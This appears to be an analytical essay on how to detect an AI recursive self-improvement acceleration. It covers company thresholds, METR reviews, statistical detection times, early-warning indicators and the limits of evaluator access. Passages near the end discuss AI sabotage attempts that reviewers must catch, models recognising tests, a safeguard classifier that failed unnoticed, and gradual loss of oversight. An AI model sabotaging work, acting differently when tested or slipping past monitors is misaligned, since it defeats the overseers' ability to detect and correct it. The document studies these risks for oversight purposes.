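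Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic estimated its research was less than twice as fast as it would be without AI. Comparing the current pace with the past pace can give a different result, so a company may have doubled its speed by one measure but not by the other. Suppose an index of capability used to rise 15 points a year and now rises 29, which is 1.9 times as fast. If ideas have become harder to find and people alone would now manage only 12 points, AI has made progress 2.4 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If more staff would have brought 20 points without AI, AI has made progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

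In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning should come while the risk is still low.

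That same week, Anthropic stated in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" the dramatic-acceleration threshold. Cotra concludes from METR's separate assessment of the company that Anthropic has already met it. METR's estimate is too imprecise to settle this, because it put the acceleration at about 2x but would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. A more cautious rule would take effect once the top of the plausible range reached 2x. With this much uncertainty, that would happen at a central estimate of about 1.3x.

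The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. The signs of this would be an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

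The second sign could come very late. In the growth equation with *r* at 1.39 and no delays, the pace reaches five times its starting level 13.3 months after full automation. Waiting three more months to confirm the increase would leave only ten days before the pace becomes infinite in the equation. If the loop itself had a three-month delay, there would be much more time, but the ability of the agents is still the better sign to watch.

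In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. A line based on configurations depends on how the research is organised, whereas Anthropic's depends on how fast it goes. Such a rule might apply as soon as an AI system can start a large training run without a person's approval. Inspectors could check this before any acceleration appeared, but a company could avoid triggering the rule by having someone approve every run without reading the plan.

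*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* criticizes existing proposals, arguing that none makes further development depend on evidence that the people responsible understand what they are building. Such a requirement would be harder to meet with just a signature, though someone would still have to decide how much understanding is enough.

Companies can also change their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, any frontier developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. He also expects developers to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. A revised threshold may well be better than the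 old one, but if a company revises it just as it approaches the old one, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the change is an improvement or an excuse.

### How soon an ideal observer could tell

Li and colleagues calculate how long it would take to tell an explosion from steady growth, even for someone who could see every improvement at a developer as it happened. In their model, improvements arrive one at a time after random waits, and each makes the software better by the same percentage. The average wait stays the same under steady growth but gets a little shorter after each improvement in an explosion.

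Take improvements of 5% each and the value of λ − β from Chan and colleagues' example, 0.39. Each improvement then raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by

*ℓ = 0.39 × log 1.05 = 0.019*

which is an increase of about 1.9%. A single wait reveals almost nothing, because random waits vary far more than that. But by the fortieth improvement, the average wait is less than half as long as on the steady path. The evidence in each wait grows roughly with the square of its position in the sequence, so the total evidence from *n* waits grows with *n*³. The number of improvements needed is about

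*n = (12z² / ℓ²)^(1/3)*

where *z* is 1.645 if the observer accepts a 5% chance of each kind of mistake. This gives 45 improvements.

The first 45 improvements take about 14 months on the steady path and a little under 10 months on the explosive path, where the model reaches infinity at 17 months. After those 45 improvements on the explosive path, software is nine times as good as at the start, and improvements are arriving 2.4 times as often.

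The result depends heavily on the size of the improvements. The 5% row comes from Li and colleagues' formulas, and the other rows use their exact results.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average months until the answer | Software quality by then | Months left (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 3.6 times | 9.4–10.8 |
| 5% | 45 | 9.7 | 9 times | about 6–8 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 17 times | 4.4–6.9 |
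| 100% | 9 | 17.3 | 512 times | 0.9–2.8 |

Progress in many small steps gives much better warning than progress in a few leaps. If each new generation of models doubled software quality, an observer would have only nine data points by the time the answer was clear, and less than three months left.

Detecting the feedback is harder for real observers than for the ideal one, who knows the original pace and exactly how strong the feedback would be. If the original pace is unknown, Li and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that detection takes about 1.6 times as many improvements. For 5% improvements that means 71 of them, or about 12 and a half months, which leaves just over four months. The ideal observer also tests only once, while someone who tests after every improvement has many more chances of a false alarm and so needs a stricter standard. If the feedback might be arbitrarily weak,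 no fixed number of improvements is enough to detect it.

But real observers may have evidence that the model leaves out. For instance, direct experiments on the returns to research effort could show whether a threshold is near before the acceleration is visible.

### Why the date stays uncertain

In Li and colleagues' model, a forecast of the explosion's date does not improve the way a weather forecast does as the day approaches, even if the forecaster knows every parameter.

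Estimates of the time left don't become proportionally more precise as the threshold gets closer, because each improvement speeds up everything after it by the same factor. The rest of the process is always a faster copy of the whole, with the same random variation relative to its length. If each improvement doubles software quality, the average time left is 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. When a doubling takes 4.5 months, the average time left is 19 months, with a range of 10 to 32. When a doubling takes one month, the average is about four months, with a range of two to seven. The range is narrower in months, but its upper end is still more than three times its lower end.

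This makes the doubling time a better basis for planning than a calendar date. Suppose a government needs twelve months to set up an inspection system and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the explosion. If each improvement doubles software quality, the government has to start while a doubling still takes at least 5.6 months. In Chan and colleagues' example, a doubling takes 4.5 months at full automation, so a government that waited until then would be too late. If each improvement is only 5%, it could start at full automation and still have about two months to spare.

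Uncertainty about the parameters makes forecasting even harder. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a spread of values for *r* that matches one of Ho and Whitfill's wide intervals. It gives a 74% chance that *r* is above 1. If it is, the median time to the explosion is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The average wait is infinite because values of *r* just above 1 produce enormous waits. Research can reduce the uncertainty about the parameters, but it can't predict when the next random improvement will arrive.

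### Slower recovery before a tipping point

Some systems recover more slowly from disturbances as they approach a threshold, which is called *critical slowing down*. A ball in a deep valley soon rolls back after a push. If the valley becomes shallower, the ball takes longer to return, and random gusts of wind move it further from the bottom. In 2009, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed critical slowing down as a possible early warning of tipping points in ecosystems, the climate and financial markets.

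Near a stable level, a small disturbance shrinks at some rate *k*. If random shocks of constant strength *v* keep arriving, the system varies around that level with

*variance = v / 2k*

As a system nears the threshold, *k* falls towards zero, so recovery takes longer and the variance rises. Battu's model of skill behaves this way. The figures below are based on his example, again on the assumption that unused skill halves every two years.

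| AI assistance | Time to recover half of a small loss of skill | Variance, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 months | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 years | 4.4 times |
| 0.58 | 20 years | 30 times |

The high level of skill disappears when AI use reaches 0.583, so the warning is very strong by the last row. But someone would have to watch for decades to see a 20-year recovery, and companies could increase their use of AI from 0.5 to 0.6 in one year.

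The method is even less suited to AI progress itself, because it applies to a system that stays near a stable level while conditions change slowly, and AI capability is climbing steeply. Analysts would first have to subtract the trend, and if they got its curve slightly wrong, what remained would contain slow swings that look just like slow recovery.

They would also have too little data. Between the latest dozen models and the dozen before, the variance in scores would have to almost triple before chance became an unlikely explanation, even if the scores were independent and the trend was exactly right. The growth equation gives another reason for doubt, because when *r* is above 1, the pace rises with every improvement and there is no stable level it could return to more slowly. A sudden large shock can also push any system over a threshold without warning.

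Critical slowing down might work better for the organisations that use AI. A hospital could switch off its AI tools for a day every few months and record how long staff took to get back to their usual speed and accuracy. If recovery took longer every year at hundreds of hospitals, managers would have a warning while staff could still cope.

### False alarms and missed ones

Indicators can also move for harmless reasons, such as a change in the mix of companies behind Todd's revenue figures or the release of one unusually large model.

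The more indicators people watch, the more false alarms they get. Suppose a regulator checks twelve independent indicators every quarter, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. At least one will go off falsely in 46% of quarters, and in 91% of years. If the regulator acts only when at least three go off in the same quarter, it will respond to a false alarm in about 2% of quarters. In practice the indicators aren't independent, because one new model can affect most of them at once. The three should therefore come from different kinds of evidence, such as efficiency measurements, defect records and experiments.

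Missed alarms are harder to notice, and saturated tests make them more likely, because a test can show that a model is below a threshold only while the model fails it. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy by February, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if 16 randomly chosen people all gave the same answer, up to 17% of their colleagues could plausibly disagree. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's next report, notes that the company's best task-based tests had saturated and that it still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but less confidently.

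The blog also mentions that the classifiers (automatic filters) guarding against chemical and biological misuse had an eleven-month gap that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. Such misuse is a separate risk from automated AI research, but the gap shows that a safeguard can fail for months without anyone knowing. Eleven months is longer than the ideal observer needs to detect an explosion made of 5% improvements.

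Outsiders usually see models later than the developer does. Suppose a company uses each model internally for three months before releasing it. In the example with 5% improvements, anyone who can study only released models would have four months left after detection instead of seven. If the original pace is also unknown, they would have little more than one month.

Evaluators with early access still depend on what the developer gives them. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release, mainly from information Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few of its own tests. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. An assessment like this is far better than none, but it is a poor way to discover something the developer has overlooked or wants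 to hide.

Giving reviewers more access can also mean that less reaches the public. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the same report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and removed nothing, but the reviewers had worked only from the company's internal report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also lost no important information to redaction beyond what it noted. Anthropic made its heavy redactions in November, after METR had seen far more of the company's records.

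Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but evaluators with more access also see more information that could help a competitor. Confidential reports to a regulator would solve this problem only if the regulator had the staff to understand them and the authority to act on them.

### What should lower concern

Good evidence against any of its four premises would weaken the claim that AI is heading for a dangerous threshold.

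The best evidence against a runaway acceleration would be that progress doesn't speed up as more research is automated. Suppose AI's share of Anthropic's research rises from 26% to over 80%, compute keeps growing as before, and a year later capability is still improving at only twice the old rate. The remaining human tasks, the need for experiments or the growing difficulty of finding ideas would be preventing further acceleration. A single quarter of slower progress would be much weaker evidence, because progress can be uneven.

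Li and colleagues' test could also provide strong evidence against feedback as powerful as in Chan and colleagues' example, if 45 improvements of 5% took 14 months instead of 10. Ruling out feedback half as strong would take about 71 improvements, or 22 months of steady growth. But that weaker loop would need about 33 months to reach infinity, so there would also be more time to look for it.

Experiments could provide an answer sooner. People should be less concerned if several developers found that *r* was well below 1 with a fixed stock of chips, and that AI was not getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. To estimate *r* well, researchers would also need to know how companies divide their spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, which is why Chan and colleagues include this in their reporting proposals.

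The most reassuring result for oversight would be a detection rate that stayed high as models became more capable. If reviewers caught all of 300 planted attempts at sabotage, the true rate of misses for attempts of that kind would probably be below 1%. The detection rate would have to hold for several generations of models, in tests the models did not recognise as tests. A fall in reported incidents would not be enough reassurance by itself.

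Concern about unchecked power should fall if rivals kept catching up with the leading developers within months, even as AI did more of the leaders' research. It should fall further if a regulator blocked a profitable use of AI and the developer complied. Crossing the threshold would look easier to reverse if companies that had relied heavily on AI agents switched them off for a month and their staff regained their old performance.

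A crash in AI share prices or slow adoption by hospitals and banks would be weak evidence about whether a threshold is near. So would an uneventful year in which developers did not publish their important measurements.

A few forecasts are specific enough to check. Cotra wrote in November 2026 that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reads the same evidence as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that AI will be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. If Anthropic's pace in November 2027 is still only about double its old pace, the fastest of these extrapolations will have failed. Development could still accelerate more slowly, or people could gradually lose oversight while the pace stays steady.
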